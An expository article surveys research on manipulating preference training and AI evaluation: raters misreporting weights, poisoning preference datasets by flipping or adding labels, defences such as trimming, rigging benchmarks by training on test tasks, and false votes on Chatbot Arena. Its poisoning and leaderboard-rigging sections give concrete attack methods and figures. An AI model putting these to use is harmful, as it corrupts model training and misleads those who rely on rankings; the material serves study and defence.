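Voters gain nothing by lying under a strategyproof rule, however much they know or however well they can compute. Two recent papers reach conclusions about preference training that at first seem to conflict. Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) proved in *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that any strategyproof training method can lose most of the benefit it could have given its raters. Wojtowicz, Si and colleagues (2026) proved in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* that ordinary preference training is already strategyproof if raters always choose the response they prefer.

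### Raters as lists of weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues represent each response as a list of numbers, called features, which might measure its length or politeness. Each rater has a weight for every feature, and a response's reward to that rater is the weighted sum of its features. The developer knows the features but must infer the weights from the labels.

Raters label fixed sets of pairs. An honest rater follows the Bradley–Terry model, so one who prefers A to B by one point chooses A only 73 per cent of the time. A dishonest rater picks a false list of weights and labels the pairs as someone with those weights would. This definition of lying is based on the weights rather than on changes to single labels, so a rater who corrects a random slip does not count as a manipulator.

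Training turns the labels into a policy. Each rater wants the policy to earn a high average reward under their own true weights. A training method is strategyproof if a rater can never raise their expected reward by labeling according to false weights, whatever labels the other raters give. The policy's welfare is the average of all the raters' rewards.

### Overstating a feature that nobody cares about

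One published method, Pessimistic Social Welfare, estimates each rater's weights separately and searches for the policy with the highest combined reward, allowing for uncertainty in the estimates. With plenty of data, this amounts to summing the weights.

When raters' rewards are added together, a rater can gain by claiming to dislike what someone else likes. Suppose rater 1 cares only about feature 1 and rater 2 only about feature 2, each with a weight of 1. Response a has half a unit of each feature, while b has three quarters of a unit of feature 1 and none of feature 2. The honest totals are 1 for a and 0.75 for b. If rater 1 claims a weight of −1 on feature 2, the reported total for a drops to 0.5 and b wins, which raises rater 1's true reward from 0.5 to 0.75. Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a similar lie works against MaxMin-RLHF, a method meant to maximise the reward of the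 worst-off rater.

The damage from a lie can also far exceed the liar's reward. The following example uses their construction with ten raters and a maximum weight of 9.

| | Feature 1 | Feature 2 | Feature 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Response a | 0.99 | 0 | 0 |
| Response b | 0 | 0.01 | 0.995 |
| Weights of each of nine honest raters | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| True weights of the tenth rater | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| False weights of the tenth rater | 0 | 0 | 9 |

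With honest reports, a wins 8.91 to 0.01. The false report gives b a total of 8.955, so b wins, although no rater cares about feature 3. The tenth rater gains 0.01 and each of the others loses 0.99.

The tenth rater can lie easily by always choosing the response with more of feature 3 when two responses differ only in that feature. An honest rater would choose at random. However, the method would need a great many labels to learn a weight as large as 9, because a rater with that true weight would choose the response with less of the feature only about once in 8,100 labels when the responses differ by one unit. The example also relies on the nine honest raters having weak preferences. If each had a weight of 9 on feature 1, the tenth could not outweigh them.

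Ordinary preference training does not estimate each rater's weights, which limits the attack. Suppose ten raters label a single pair, a and b, equally often. The nine honest raters choose a 73 per cent of the time. The tenth does the most damage by always choosing b, which reduces a's share of the labels from 71 to 66 per cent, so a stays ahead.

### The welfare cost of strategyproofness

Switching to a strategyproof method would stop these lies but perform badly in the worst case. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that with k raters, every such method has cases in which it loses at least (k − 1)/k of the attainable welfare, or comes arbitrarily close to losing that much. With ten raters, that is 90 per cent, however many labels are collected.

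The proof turns a training method into a voting rule:

1. Start with an election and make each candidate a response with a feature of its own, so that a rater's weights can express any ranking. Give each rater a weight of 1 for their favourite, slightly less than 1 for their second choice and almost nothing for the rest.
2. Train on these raters' labels and elect the response that the policy produces. If no rater can gain by lying to the training method, no voter can gain by lying in this election.
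3. Apply the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: without randomness, the rule must follow one fixed voter or always choose between the same two candidates.
4. Find an election in which such a rule does badly. If it follows one rater, let that rater narrowly prefer a to b while the other nine rank b first and a last. The rule chooses a, for a total reward of about 1, although b would give almost 10. If it can elect only two candidates, let all the raters put two others at the top. The winner is then worth almost nothing.

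Adding a lottery does not avoid the loss, because by Gibbard's 1977 theorem it can only mix one-voter and two-candidate rules. Kleine Buening and colleagues give every rater a different favourite but the same second choice, taken from a long list. Choosing that second choice would give ten raters a total of almost 10. Rules that follow one voter never choose it, and each two-candidate rule can choose only two entries, so if the list has 400 entries, at least one has at most a 0.5 per cent chance of being chosen. When that entry is the shared second choice, the expected total is at most about 1.05.

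In these extreme cases, the rule either chooses a response that nearly everyone strongly dislikes or passes over a compromise that everyone would have accepted. The theorem does not estimate how much a strategyproof method would lose with real raters.

### Taking the median of the weights

Kleine Buening and colleagues propose a method that is approximately strategyproof under stricter assumptions:

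1. Use each rater's labels to estimate that rater's weights, along with the range of weights that the labels leave plausible.
2. For each feature, take the median of the raters' weights instead of their sum.
3. Give each policy the lowest value that any plausible set of medians allows, and choose the policy whose lowest value is highest.

In the example, taking the median cancels the tenth rater's lie, because the reported weights on feature 3 are nine zeros and one 9, and their median is zero. The median also removed the incentive to lie in the earlier example of marks out of ten. With several features, the type of median matters. One type is the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the reports. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2023) found in *On the Strategyproofness of the Geometric Median* that it is not even approximately strategyproof in general,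 and that it comes closer only when there are many users.

Taking the median feature by feature works if a policy can raise or lower each feature independently. The best policy then maximizes every feature with a positive median weight and minimizes every feature with a negative one, so only the sign of the median matters. A rater who likes a feature gains nothing by exaggerating, because the policy already maximizes the feature if the median is positive, and the rater cannot pull the median above zero if it is negative. The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem does not apply because each feature has its own election between two options, more and less. The independence condition fails in the proof of the welfare cost, where producing one response rules out all the others. Real features often conflict too, since a response can't be both very short and very detailed.

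If the developer knew the reported weights exactly, the median method would be fully strategyproof. With a limited number of labels, Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that with probability at least 1 − δ, a rater's gain from lying is at most

constant × κ × √((d + log(k/δ)) / n),

where d is the number of features, k the number of raters and n the number of labels per rater. Some incentive to lie remains because a small positive weight can look negative after a run of unlucky labels. A rater may exaggerate to protect its sign, though the paper argues that this kind of exaggeration does not worsen the welfare guarantee.

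The factor κ measures how poorly the labeled pairs cover the possible policies. Suppose there is one feature, and policies can raise or lower it by one unit. If every labeled pair differs by one unit in that feature, κ is 1. If only one pair in a hundred does and the rest do not differ, κ is 10, and the rater must supply 100 times as many labels to get the same bound. Guarantees for learning from stored data usually require good coverage of only the best policy, but here the data must cover every policy because a false report could steer training towards any of them. Raters cannot change κ, since it depends on the pairs and not the labels.

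The method also has a welfare guarantee. With k raters who each supply n labels, its distance from the best policy is at most the sum of two terms, one proportional to 1/√k and the other to k/√n. Adding raters shrinks the first term but increases the second. To keep the second term steady with ten times as many raters, each rater must supply about 100 times as many labels. The constants in the bound also grow exponentially with the strength of the raters' preferences. In the ten-rater example, the bound on the estimation error includes a factor of about 8,000.

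The 1/√k term assumes that the median weight approaches the average as the number of raters grows. Kleine Buening and colleagues say this holds for every distribution without heavy tails, but it does not hold for lopsided ones. If one rater in ten has a weight of +10 on a feature and the other nine have −1, the average is +0.1 and the median is −1, however many raters there are. The method then reduces a feature that would raise total welfare. The guarantee therefore holds only if the average and median weights agree, as they do when preferences are symmetrical.

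### Impact, voting by issues and random dictatorship

Wojtowicz and colleagues study how well a model's choices serve each person, setting aside the problem of estimating weights. They also use weighted sums of known features. In their setting, users give the trained model queries, each a choice between two responses, and the model picks one at random, with Bradley–Terry probabilities.

Suppose one response in a query has three more units of detail than the other and one fewer unit of warmth, and the model chooses it 90 per cent of the time. A coin toss would choose it 50 per cent of the time, so the model's lean towards it is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. Multiplying this lean by the feature differences gives +1.2 for detail and −0.4 for warmth. The model's impact is the average of these products for each feature over all queries, which measures how much more of that feature the model's choices deliver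 than a coin toss would.

A rater with a weight of 1 on detail and 2 on warmth gains 1.2 − 0.8 = 0.4 from this query. In general, a rater's welfare is the weighted sum of the impact, which is much simpler than how welfare depends on the model's parameters. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that any mixture of two achievable impacts is achievable, at least as a limit. They also showed how to find a model that produces a chosen impact.

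This makes it easier to see what a strategyproof method looks like. A method is strategyproof exactly when each rater in effect faces a menu of impacts, set by the other raters' reports alone, and gets their favourite item from it. Wojtowicz and colleagues study two families of methods that meet this condition:

- **Voting by issues** holds a separate vote on every query. Each rater's report counts as a vote for one of the two responses. The probability that the model chooses a response must never fall when that response gains a vote, and a unanimous vote must settle the query.
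- **Random dictatorship** draws one rater by lottery and answers as that rater would. The developer fixes the odds before collecting any reports.

Voting by issues is strategyproof because a rater's welfare is a sum with one term per query. Each vote affects only the term for its own query, and an honest vote makes that term as high as the rater can make it. Random dictatorship is a special case in which a response's probability equals its weighted share of the votes. A single model that answers at random can have the same average impact as random dictatorship, exactly or to any desired accuracy, so a separate model for each person isn't necessary.

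### When raters report only directions

Ordinary preference training is closely related to these methods. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, if raters and users face the same mix of queries, a model fitted to pooled labels has the same impact as a procedure that answers each query by copying a randomly chosen rater's label. The equivalence holds on average over all queries, so the model's answer to a single query can differ from the raters' answers.

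If raters always choose the response they prefer, their labels are votes without noise and preference training becomes voting by issues, so it is strategyproof. If each rater's share of the labels is also constant across queries, preference training is a random dictatorship, in which a rater's chance of being the dictator equals that share.

When labels are noisy, raters again have an incentive to lie. An honest rater who prefers A by one point chooses it 73 per cent of the time, but would do better by choosing it every time. In a pool of ten equal raters, this would raise A's share of the labels by about 2.7 percentage points. Exaggerating helps the rater whatever the others do, so the rater doesn't need to know their labels.

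This is why the corollary is compatible with Kleine Buening and colleagues' finding that existing training methods can be manipulated. In their model, how often a rater chooses A shows how strongly they prefer it, so a rater can misreport that strength. Noise-free labels show only which response the rater prefers. The two papers also use different definitions of honesty. A rater who always picks the better response is truthful in the noise-free case but is exaggerating under the Bradley–Terry model. If all raters exaggerated without limit, their labels would become noise-free, and training would approach a random dictatorship.

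The corollary is a good approximation even when labels are not perfectly consistent. Wojtowicz and colleagues show that the approximation error shrinks exponentially as preferences become clearer. If every rater prefers one response by at least five points on every query, and so labels consistently more than 99 per cent of the time, the impact is within 0.7 per cent of the average distance between two responses' features. With a minimum margin of one point, the bound is 37 per cent.

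Neither paper relies on computational hardness. Kleine Buening and colleagues' theorem concerns whether profitable lies exist, and the lies in their examples take a few multiplications to compute. In the noise-free case, no profitable lie exists.

A random dictatorship can still lose welfare when the labels are noise-free, because they no longer show who cares most. Suppose one of ten raters prefers A to B by ten points and the other nine prefer B by one point each. Choosing A gives the higher total, but a random dictatorship with equal odds chooses B 90 per cent of the time and does worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, whatever odds the developer sets, a random dictatorship can achieve an arbitrarily small fraction of the attainable welfare.

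The researchers found smaller losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and chatbot responses. The loss was limited in all four and lower where the average majority was larger. In the kidney and food data, people mostly agreed on the direction of their preferences but differed in the strength. This evidence is more relevant to everyday training than either worst-case theorem, though it covers only four datasets and the welfare measurements depend on weights that the researchers had to estimate.

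### Why a lie can still change the top response

The corollary measures a rater's welfare over all the model's pairwise choices, while the earlier example showed only that a lie can change which response scores highest. This difference explains why the two seem to conflict. In the example, the labels had no noise, and 11 of 100 raters put b ahead of a by falsely labeling c above a. For the three responses in that example, the fitted model would choose as follows.

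| Query | All raters honest | After 11 false labels |
|---|---|---|
| a or b | b 45 per cent of the time | b 50.5 per cent |
| b or c | b always | b 94.5 per cent |
| a or c | a always | a 94.5 per cent |

Suppose one of the 11 raters values b at 1, a at 0.8 and c at 0. By labeling falsely, this rater gains about 0.01 on the first query but loses about 0.05 on the second and 0.04 on the third. If users send all three queries equally often, lying leaves the rater worse off, as the corollary predicts.

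If the developer instead uses only the response with the highest score, the rater gets b rather than a, a gain of 0.2, and never sees c. Training that pushes a model strongly towards high scores has a similar effect.

The rater also gains from lying if users only ask the model to choose between a and b. The false labels on a and c then do the rater no harm, because no user asks about that pair, but they still raise b's chance of being chosen from 45 to 50.5 per cent. The corollary rules out this case by requiring the same mix of queries in training and in use. But a developer chooses the training pairs in advance and can only estimate what users will ask.

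### Noise, linearity and known features

Both papers assume that each rater has stable preferences that labels can report, with or without noise. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that people often answer without a real opinion or form one on the spot. In two preference datasets, they found that raters' inconsistency was systematic and tended in particular directions. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on harmfulness for 18.6 per cent of prompts. Such errors break the noise-free assumption, and they don't resemble the random errors in the Bradley–Terry model either. When a rater has no settled preference, it is unclear what an honest label would be.

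The assumption that rewards are weighted sums of features is less restrictive than it sounds, because a developer can add features that combine or transform others. For example, if raters like moderate length, the developer can include length squared as well as length. But the developer has to know which features to include. Wojtowicz and colleagues used 15 features to describe each chatbot response in their experiment with 2,387 raters, and they do not claim that 15 are enough in practice.

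The guarantees from Kleine Buening and colleagues hold exactly only if the model's internal representation of responses stays fixed while training adjusts a final set of weights. If training also changes the representation, or the features leave out something raters care about, the guarantees apply only to an approximation of the model. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave rewards that are not weighted sums to later work. Their median method requires the developer to record who gave each label and to collect enough labels from every rater to estimate that rater's weight for each feature.

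## Flipping labels in a stored preference dataset

Someone who can edit the finished dataset can change any rater's labels, whereas a rater can falsify only their own. Voting theorists would call this bribery, though the editor may not have to pay anyone. *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) contains the closest result to a manipulation-hardness theorem for preference labels. It shows that choosing which labels to flip is NP-hard in general if the attacker wants training to produce one particular policy. Pushing the model in some general direction is much easier, and is probably all most attackers would want.

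### What one flip does

Yang and colleagues study direct preference optimisation, which needs no separate reward model. It gives each response the score

T × log(probability under the trained policy / probability under the starting model)

and fits these scores to the labels with the Bradley–Terry model. A higher value of T, the temperature, keeps the policy closer to the starting model.

The theorems cover log-linear policies, in which each response has a fixed list of features and its probability is proportional to e raised to a weighted sum of those features. Training adjusts only the weights, and a penalty discourages large changes.

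Each label pulls the weights towards the response it prefers, and the pull weakens as the policy comes to agree with the label. Suppose T is 1 and the two responses differ by one unit in a single feature. If the current scores give the label a probability of 90 per cent, it pulls with a strength of 0.1. After a flip, it pulls the other way with a strength of 0.9, a total change of 1. At 60 per cent, the strengths are 0.4 and 0.6, and the change is again 1. In general, a flip changes the total pull by

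T × (features of the originally rejected response − features of the originally preferred response),

whatever the weights are. The total pull is the gradient of the training loss with its sign reversed, so each flip shifts the gradient by a fixed vector.

Training settles where the gradient is zero. To make it settle at chosen weights, the attacker needs a set of flips that together shift the gradient there by exactly the negative of its clean value. The attacker can either flip each label or leave it alone, so the problem is to choose a subset of the possible shifts with a given sum.

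### Three aims in one dimension

Suppose length is the only feature, and the dataset has five pairs of responses, each labeled in favor of the longer one. The differences in length are 0.8, 0.7, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. T is 1, and the penalty is half the square of the change in the weight on length. Training with no labels flipped raises this weight by 0.88.

An attacker wants training to leave the weight exactly at its starting value. There, each label contributes half its difference to the gradient, so the flipped differences must add up to half the total of 2.4. Choosing which labels to flip is therefore an instance of PARTITION, the problem of splitting numbers into two groups with equal sums, which is also used to prove that manipulating weighted voting is hard.

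| Labels flipped | Sum of their differences | Change in the weight |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.88 |
| 0.7 and 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 |
| 0.8 and 0.3 | 1.1 | +0.07 |
| 0.8 and 0.7 | 1.5 | −0.22 |

Flipping the labels with differences of 0.7 and 0.5 hits the target exactly. Finding such a set is easy with five labels but can be very hard with thousands of labels whose differences have many digits.

Getting close to the target weight is easier than hitting it exactly, much as one extra voter removes the difficulty of manipulating a Borda count. Flipping the labels for 0.8 and 0.3 misses the required sum by 0.1 and leaves the weight only 0.07 from the target. Yang and colleagues prove that a small miss in the gradient always produces a small error in the weights. With one feature, the attacker can round the differences and keep a record of the sums that some group of labels can reach. With many features,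 this stops working because the record must cover every combination of their values. Even two possible values for each of 768 features would give more than 10²³¹ combinations. The approximate problem is also NP-hard in general.

Pushing as far as possible in one direction needs no search. If the attacker can flip two labels and wants the lowest possible weight on length, the best choice is the two with the largest differences. With many features, each flip has, to first order, a separate effect on the attacker's target score, so the attacker again picks the labels with the largest effects. This estimate becomes less accurate with more flips, but the calculation stays easy. This easy version is the one that matters for someone who wants a model to flatter its users, because they don't need any particular set of weights.

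### How many flips a target needs

Yang and colleagues also prove a limit that holds however much computing power the attacker has:

number of flips ≥ (‖g‖ − ε) / (2T).

The clean gradient at the target weights is g, and its length ‖g‖ measures how strongly the honest labels and the penalty pull the weights away from the target. The error the attacker will tolerate is ε. One flip can contribute at most 2T, because each feature list has length at most 1, so two lists differ by at most 2.

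In the length example, ‖g‖ is 1.2, so the attacker needs at least 0.6 flips by the bound, which rounds up to one. But the attacker needs two, because every difference is well below 2.

The gradient is a sum over all labels. If a developer collects twice as many labels with the same pattern, their total contribution to the gradient doubles, and so does the number of flips needed to cancel it. The attacker therefore has to flip a roughly constant share of the dataset, as in an election with a real majority.

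A low temperature weakens the honest labels as well as each flip, so it protects the data less than it appears to from the formula. When the target is the starting model, the temperature T cancels out of the bound.

A further result takes account of the directions in which flips pull. If B is the largest effect of any single flip and μ is the greatest overlap between the directions of any two, K flips can produce a total pull of at most

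B × √(K + μK(K − 1)).

Ten flips can produce at most 3.2B when μ is 0 and at most 10B when μ is 1. If the target needs more than the limit, no attack with K flips can reach it. In a random sample from Stanford Human Preferences, a public preference dataset, μ was 0.807, so the limit for ten flips was 9.1B. On data like this, the certificate is hardly stronger than counting flips. To use it, a developer also has to know which target to check.

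### How often approximate methods succeed

Yang and colleagues tested two approximate methods. One uses lattice reduction, a technique from number theory, to look for the smallest set of flips. The other is greedy and chooses one label to flip at a time. In each test, they planted a set of flips, computed the resulting target and checked whether the method could recover the set.

| Method and data | Labels | Features | Planted flips | Recovery |
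|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lattice, synthetic | 20 | 64 | 5 | Almost perfect with a low penalty on extra flips, poor with a high one |
| Greedy, synthetic | 200 | 200 | 1 to 60 | Perfect up to 3, then a gradual decline |
| Lattice, Stanford | 50 | 768 | 7 | Near perfect with a low penalty, poor with a high one |
| Greedy, Stanford | 401 | 768 | 10 | Better when the labels' effects overlapped little, worse in a random sample |

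The lattice method failed when its penalty was so high that it flipped too few labels. The greedy method failed when many labels had similar effects, because an early wrong choice could lead to others. In one test with 50 Stanford labels, both methods found all seven planted flips and no others. The lattice method took 0.69 seconds and the greedy method took about 0.0001 seconds.

These tests are easier than the theorem's hard cases. None had more labels than features, so the equations usually have at most one solution, which ordinary linear algebra can find without a search. Every test also had a solution by design. Fifty labels allow only about 10¹⁵ sets of flips, so if an attacker chose a policy without looking at the data, almost certainly no set would produce it exactly.

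In October, *Robust Direct Preference Optimization Under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) tested the greedy method on a harder problem, using 6,000 labels from each of three datasets, with 384 features and no planted solution. The target was the reverse of everything the model had learned from the honest labels. Flipping every label would achieve this, so the test measured how close the method could get with fewer flips.

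| Labels flipped | Share of the target gradient left uncancelled |
|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 67 to 70 per cent |
| 10 per cent | 48 to 52 per cent |
| 20 per cent | 24 to 27 per cent |
| 30 per cent | 10 to 17 per cent |

The method got reasonably close, but only by flipping a large part of the dataset. The experiment does not show whether a better search could have done more with the same number of flips.

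### Directional pushes on neural reward models

An attacker who only wants to raise or lower the score of certain responses may need far fewer flips. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024) tested such attacks on neural reward models in *Preference Poisoning Attacks on Reward Model Learning*. For safety training with LLaMA-7B, a language model with about seven billion parameters, flipping 0.3 per cent of the labels succeeded almost every time. It also significantly affected the policies they then trained with the corrupted reward model.

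Success varied across the other areas tested, which were simulated robots, Atari games and product recommendations. In many cases, flipping 1 to 10 per cent of the labels succeeded nearly every time. As the one-dimensional example would suggest, simple methods that rank the labels and flip those at the top were often as good as more elaborate optimisation, and sometimes much better.

Wu and colleagues tried several defences designed for other kinds of data poisoning, and none worked consistently. In the safety case, the attack still succeeded nearly every time. They also point out that a drop of more than 10 per cent in a reward model's accuracy may not look suspicious, because honest people disagree about preferences.

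### Adding pairs instead of flipping them

Nika, Nöther and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences*, studied an attacker who can add new labeled pairs but cannot alter existing labels. They calculated how many added pairs are enough to produce a chosen policy, and that number grows in proportion to the size of the existing dataset.

Yang and colleagues describe this as the number the attacker needs, but the theorem proves only that it is sufficient. Nika and colleagues prove a lower bound for direct preference optimisation that falls as the dataset grows, because the existing labels might already favour the attacker's target, in which case the attacker may not have to add anything.

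If the honest labels consistently oppose the target, however, the attacker must add pairs in proportion to the dataset's size. In the log-linear case, an added pair has a pull of at most 2T, so the lower bound on flips also applies to added pairs. Flipping is more efficient because it removes an honest label as well as adding a false one. In the length example, matching one flip takes two added pairs with the same difference in length.

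### Training that resists flipped labels

In their October paper, Yang and colleagues base their defences on the fact that each flip has a fixed effect. The effect is the same size whichever way the label points, so a developer can calculate it without knowing which labels are false. Their simplest method, trimming, discards the K labels whose flips would have the largest effect and trains on the rest. A softer version keeps these labels but gives them less weight.

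Trimming guarantees that any set of up to K flips leaves the gradient within a known distance of the clean one, even if the attacker knows about the defence. Part of that distance is the error from discarding honest labels. The rest comes from flipped labels that remain after trimming and is at most K/(N − K) times the largest effect of any label kept, where N is the total number of labels.

The researchers tested the defence on 160,000 Stanford labels with 30 per cent flipped, which they describe as a severe stress test and not an estimate of real attacks. The table shows the Kullback–Leibler divergence between each trained policy and one trained normally on clean labels, measured over 100 candidate responses per prompt, where zero means no difference.

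| Training method | Random flips | Flips with the largest effects | Flips aimed at a chosen policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.041 | 0.155 | 0.289 |
| Trimming | 0.039 | 0.018 | 0.335 |
| Extra penalty on weight changes | 0.087 | 0.109 | 0.130 |
| Trimming and extra penalty | 0.092 | 0.080 | 0.118 |
| Correction for random errors | 0.010 | 0.304 | 1.079 |

Under standard training, the aimed flips did about seven times as much damage as the same number of random ones. The correction for random errors was the best method against random flips and by far the worst against aimed ones. A developer who treats an attack as ordinary noise could therefore make it much more damaging.

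Trimming worked very well when the attacker flipped exactly the labels it removes. Against aimed flips, trimming alone was worse than no defence, because it discarded only 42 per cent of the false labels and also removed influential honest ones. Combining it with the extra penalty helped, but a method designed for changes in the population of raters did slightly better, at 0.103.

Even when nobody attacks, the extra penalty moves the policy 0.069 away from the clean one. In the tests on three datasets, when only 5 per cent of labels were flipped, every method that used the penalty produced a policy further from the clean one than undefended training did.

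The developer must also choose K without knowing how many labels are false. In each of nine trials with 20 per cent of the labels flipped, Yang and colleagues selected the K that brought the policy closest to the clean policy, which a real developer would not have. For trimming alone, the selected K was zero, meaning no trimming, in eight of the nine trials.

### Large networks and access to the data

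In a large network, training changes the features as well as the final weights, so the effect of flipping a label changes during training. Yang and colleagues derive a formula for the effect at any given moment, but even if the flips cancel the gradient at the target, training may settle somewhere else. The NP-hard selection problem therefore applies when a developer trains only a final layer on fixed features, and is only a rough guide to full training. Nika and colleagues say it is unclear whether an attacker can impose a chosen policy on more general models at all.

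Evidence for the defence is limited beyond the log-linear case. Yang and colleagues tried it on a network with 272 adjustable weights and 30 per cent of the labels flipped. Trimming with the extra penalty again did best and trimming alone did worst, but the network is tiny compared with a language model. The evidence for directional pushes is stronger at scale because of the LLaMA-7B result, which does not depend on fixed effects.

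The most demanding attacks require the attacker to see the whole dataset, know the features and be able to change any label. An employee of the developer or of a labeling contractor might have this access, and so might an intruder or the publisher of a dataset that others download. A language model would have much of this access if a developer let it clean or edit the stored labels.

Wu and colleagues suggest that an attacker could join a crowdsourcing platform, create fake accounts, pay existing raters or infect their devices with malware. In a pool of 300 raters who label equally often, each labels roughly 0.3 per cent of the dataset. But a single rater can falsify only the pairs they receive, so they are in a weaker position than an attacker who can choose which labels to flip from all those available.

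Developers can detect labels flipped after collection by comparing the dataset with a protected earlier copy. This check doesn't catch false labels that a rater submitted, because the earlier copy contains them too.

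## Leaderboards that rank models by votes or by tasks

Public leaderboards rank language models by their scores on a set of tasks or by people's votes. A high rank brings a developer customers, publicity and funding, so developers have a reason to steer the result. On task leaderboards, finding the smallest manipulation that works is NP-hard under some rules, but real leaderboards are small enough for a computer to find it. On vote leaderboards, an attacker's main obstacle is the number of votes needed, but some kinds of steering need no false votes.

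### Training on a task as shift bribery

A benchmark is a set of test tasks with known answers. A developer can cheat by training a model on the test data. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* (Gordienko, Schollmeyer and colleagues, 2026) treats this as bribery in an election where the tasks are voters and the models are candidates. Each task ranks the models by score, and the leaderboard combines the rankings.

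The corresponding problem in voting theory is shift bribery, in which a briber pays voters to move one candidate up their ballots while leaving the other candidates in the same order. Training a model on a task has the same effect, because it raises that model's score on the task and no other model's. Gordienko and colleagues give each task a fixed cost, however far the model climbs, so the developer may as well move it to first place.

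Suppose a task ranks four models in the order x, y, p, z, and the developer of p trains it on that task. The Borda points from the task change as follows.

| | x | y | p | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| After training | 2 | 1 | 3 | 0 |

Model p gains three points on x and y but only two on z. A task that z leads might help more against z. The developer needs a set of tasks that closes the gap with every rival at once, so ranking the tasks from most to least useful is not enough.

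Earlier work proved that Borda shift bribery is NP-hard, even if every voter costs the same to bribe. Gordienko and colleagues show how to turn any such election into a table of benchmark scores, which makes the developer's problem NP-hard too. The result also covers mean win rate, a common leaderboard rule that averages the share of models a model matches or beats on each task. Without ties, mean win rate ranks models in the same order as the Borda count.

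This hardness offers little protection. A fast method can find a set with at most one and a half times the minimum number of tasks, plus one. If 12 tasks are enough, it finds a set of at most 19. A benchmark with 24 tasks also has only about 17 million possible sets, so a computer can try them all.

### How many tasks a developer needs

Gordienko and colleagues therefore measured robustness directly. For each model on a leaderboard, they calculated the smallest number of tasks its developer would have to train on to move it to first place. They did this for two leaderboards, one based on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning tasks, and the other on MMLU, a set of exam questions divided by subject. The table gives the median over all target models.

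| Rule for combining tasks | BIG-Bench Hard (24 tasks, 4,507 models) | MMLU (57 subjects, 22 models) |
|---|---|---|
| Mean win rate | 22 (92 per cent) | 44.5 (78 per cent) |
| Arithmetic mean | 13 (54 per cent) | 16 (28 per cent) |
| Median | 12 (50 per cent) | 23 (40 per cent) |
| Pairwise majority | 12 (50 per cent) | 29 (51 per cent) |

Under pairwise majority, the target has to match or beat each rival on at least half the tasks. Training on half of them is therefore always enough, as it is under the median.

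A made-up example shows why matching the leader on mean win rate takes so many more tasks. Suppose the leader beats 95 per cent of models on an average task and the target beats 50 per cent. Training on a task lifts the target's win rate on it from about 50 to 100 per cent, so reaching an average of 95 takes 22 of the 24 tasks. Now suppose the benchmark averages scores instead, and the leader's average is 70 and the target's is 45. The target is 600 points behind over 24 tasks, and each perfect score adds about 55, so 11 tasks are enough. Fewer tasks are needed because a perfect score is 30 points above the leader's average, whereas a perfect win rate is only 5 points above the leader's.

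These counts are more useful to a defender than the hardness proof, because computational difficulty doesn't predict how much cheating a rule requires. Finding the smallest set of tasks is NP-hard in general for both mean win rate and pairwise majority. For the arithmetic mean, a developer only has to sort the tasks by possible gain. But on BIG-Bench Hard, the typical target needs one task fewer under pairwise majority than under the arithmetic mean.

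Using more tasks also raises a developer's risk of getting caught, because auditors look for particular test sets in a model's training data. If an audit had an independent 10 per cent chance of detecting each task's test set, it would catch a developer who used 13 tasks about 75 per cent of the time, and one who used 22 about 90 per cent of the time.

However, a median can obscure the most likely cases of cheating, because strong models start closer to the top. On MMLU, three of the 22 models can rank first under the arithmetic mean with five or fewer subjects, including the leader, which needs none. Under mean win rate, only the leader can.

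Gordienko and colleagues assume that training on a task produces a perfect score on it and does not lower scores on others. Leaked data may help less than that, so real developers could need to train on more tasks. Mean win rate also has a drawback, because a model's result depends on which other models are on the leaderboard. Partly for this reason, the HELM project, which published the MMLU results, used mean scores in its 2025 leaderboard.

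### Bribery in a very large electorate

Shift bribery under the Borda count is hard partly because a briber cannot bribe a fraction of a voter. In *Continuous Computational Social Choice*, Koutecký, Melissinos and colleagues (2026) studied electorates that grow without limit while the share of each type of voter stays fixed. Voters of one type have the same ranking and prices. In this setting, the briber can bribe any fraction of a type, and linear programming, a standard optimisation technique, solves the problem quickly.

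Suppose the best plan bribes 12.4 per cent of one type of voter. If there are 10,000 voters of that type, the attacker bribes exactly 1,240, but if there are ten, the attacker must round 1.24 up to two. Rounding up is safe because moving the candidate higher on another ballot never hurts it. If the numbers of types and candidates are fixed, the extra cost of rounding stays bounded and soon becomes negligible as the electorate grows.

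Borda bribery is still NP-hard in the continuous model when swapping each pair of candidates on a ballot can have its own price, so this hardness can't come from voters being indivisible.

A benchmark with 24 tasks is far from this limit, because with thousands of models each task will usually produce a different ranking. A leaderboard with millions of votes is closer in size, but its raters compare pairs of models instead of submitting full rankings, which already makes an attacker's calculation easy.

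### False votes on Chatbot Arena

Chatbot Arena, later called LMArena and now Arena, is the best-known leaderboard based on votes. A visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two anonymous models and votes for the better one. The site then reveals the models' names. The visitors are raters, and their votes are preference labels. The site ranks the models by fitting a Bradley–Terry model to the votes.

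Anonymity is supposed to stop raters from favouring a particular model. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), a study done with the site's developers, found that an attacker could recognise most models' responses more than 95 per cent of the time. The researchers then simulated attacks on a copy of about 1.7 million past votes. The attacker voted only when the target model seemed to be present, so it had to request many comparisons for each vote.

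| Change in the target's rank | Votes cast | Comparisons requested |
|---|---|---|
| 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

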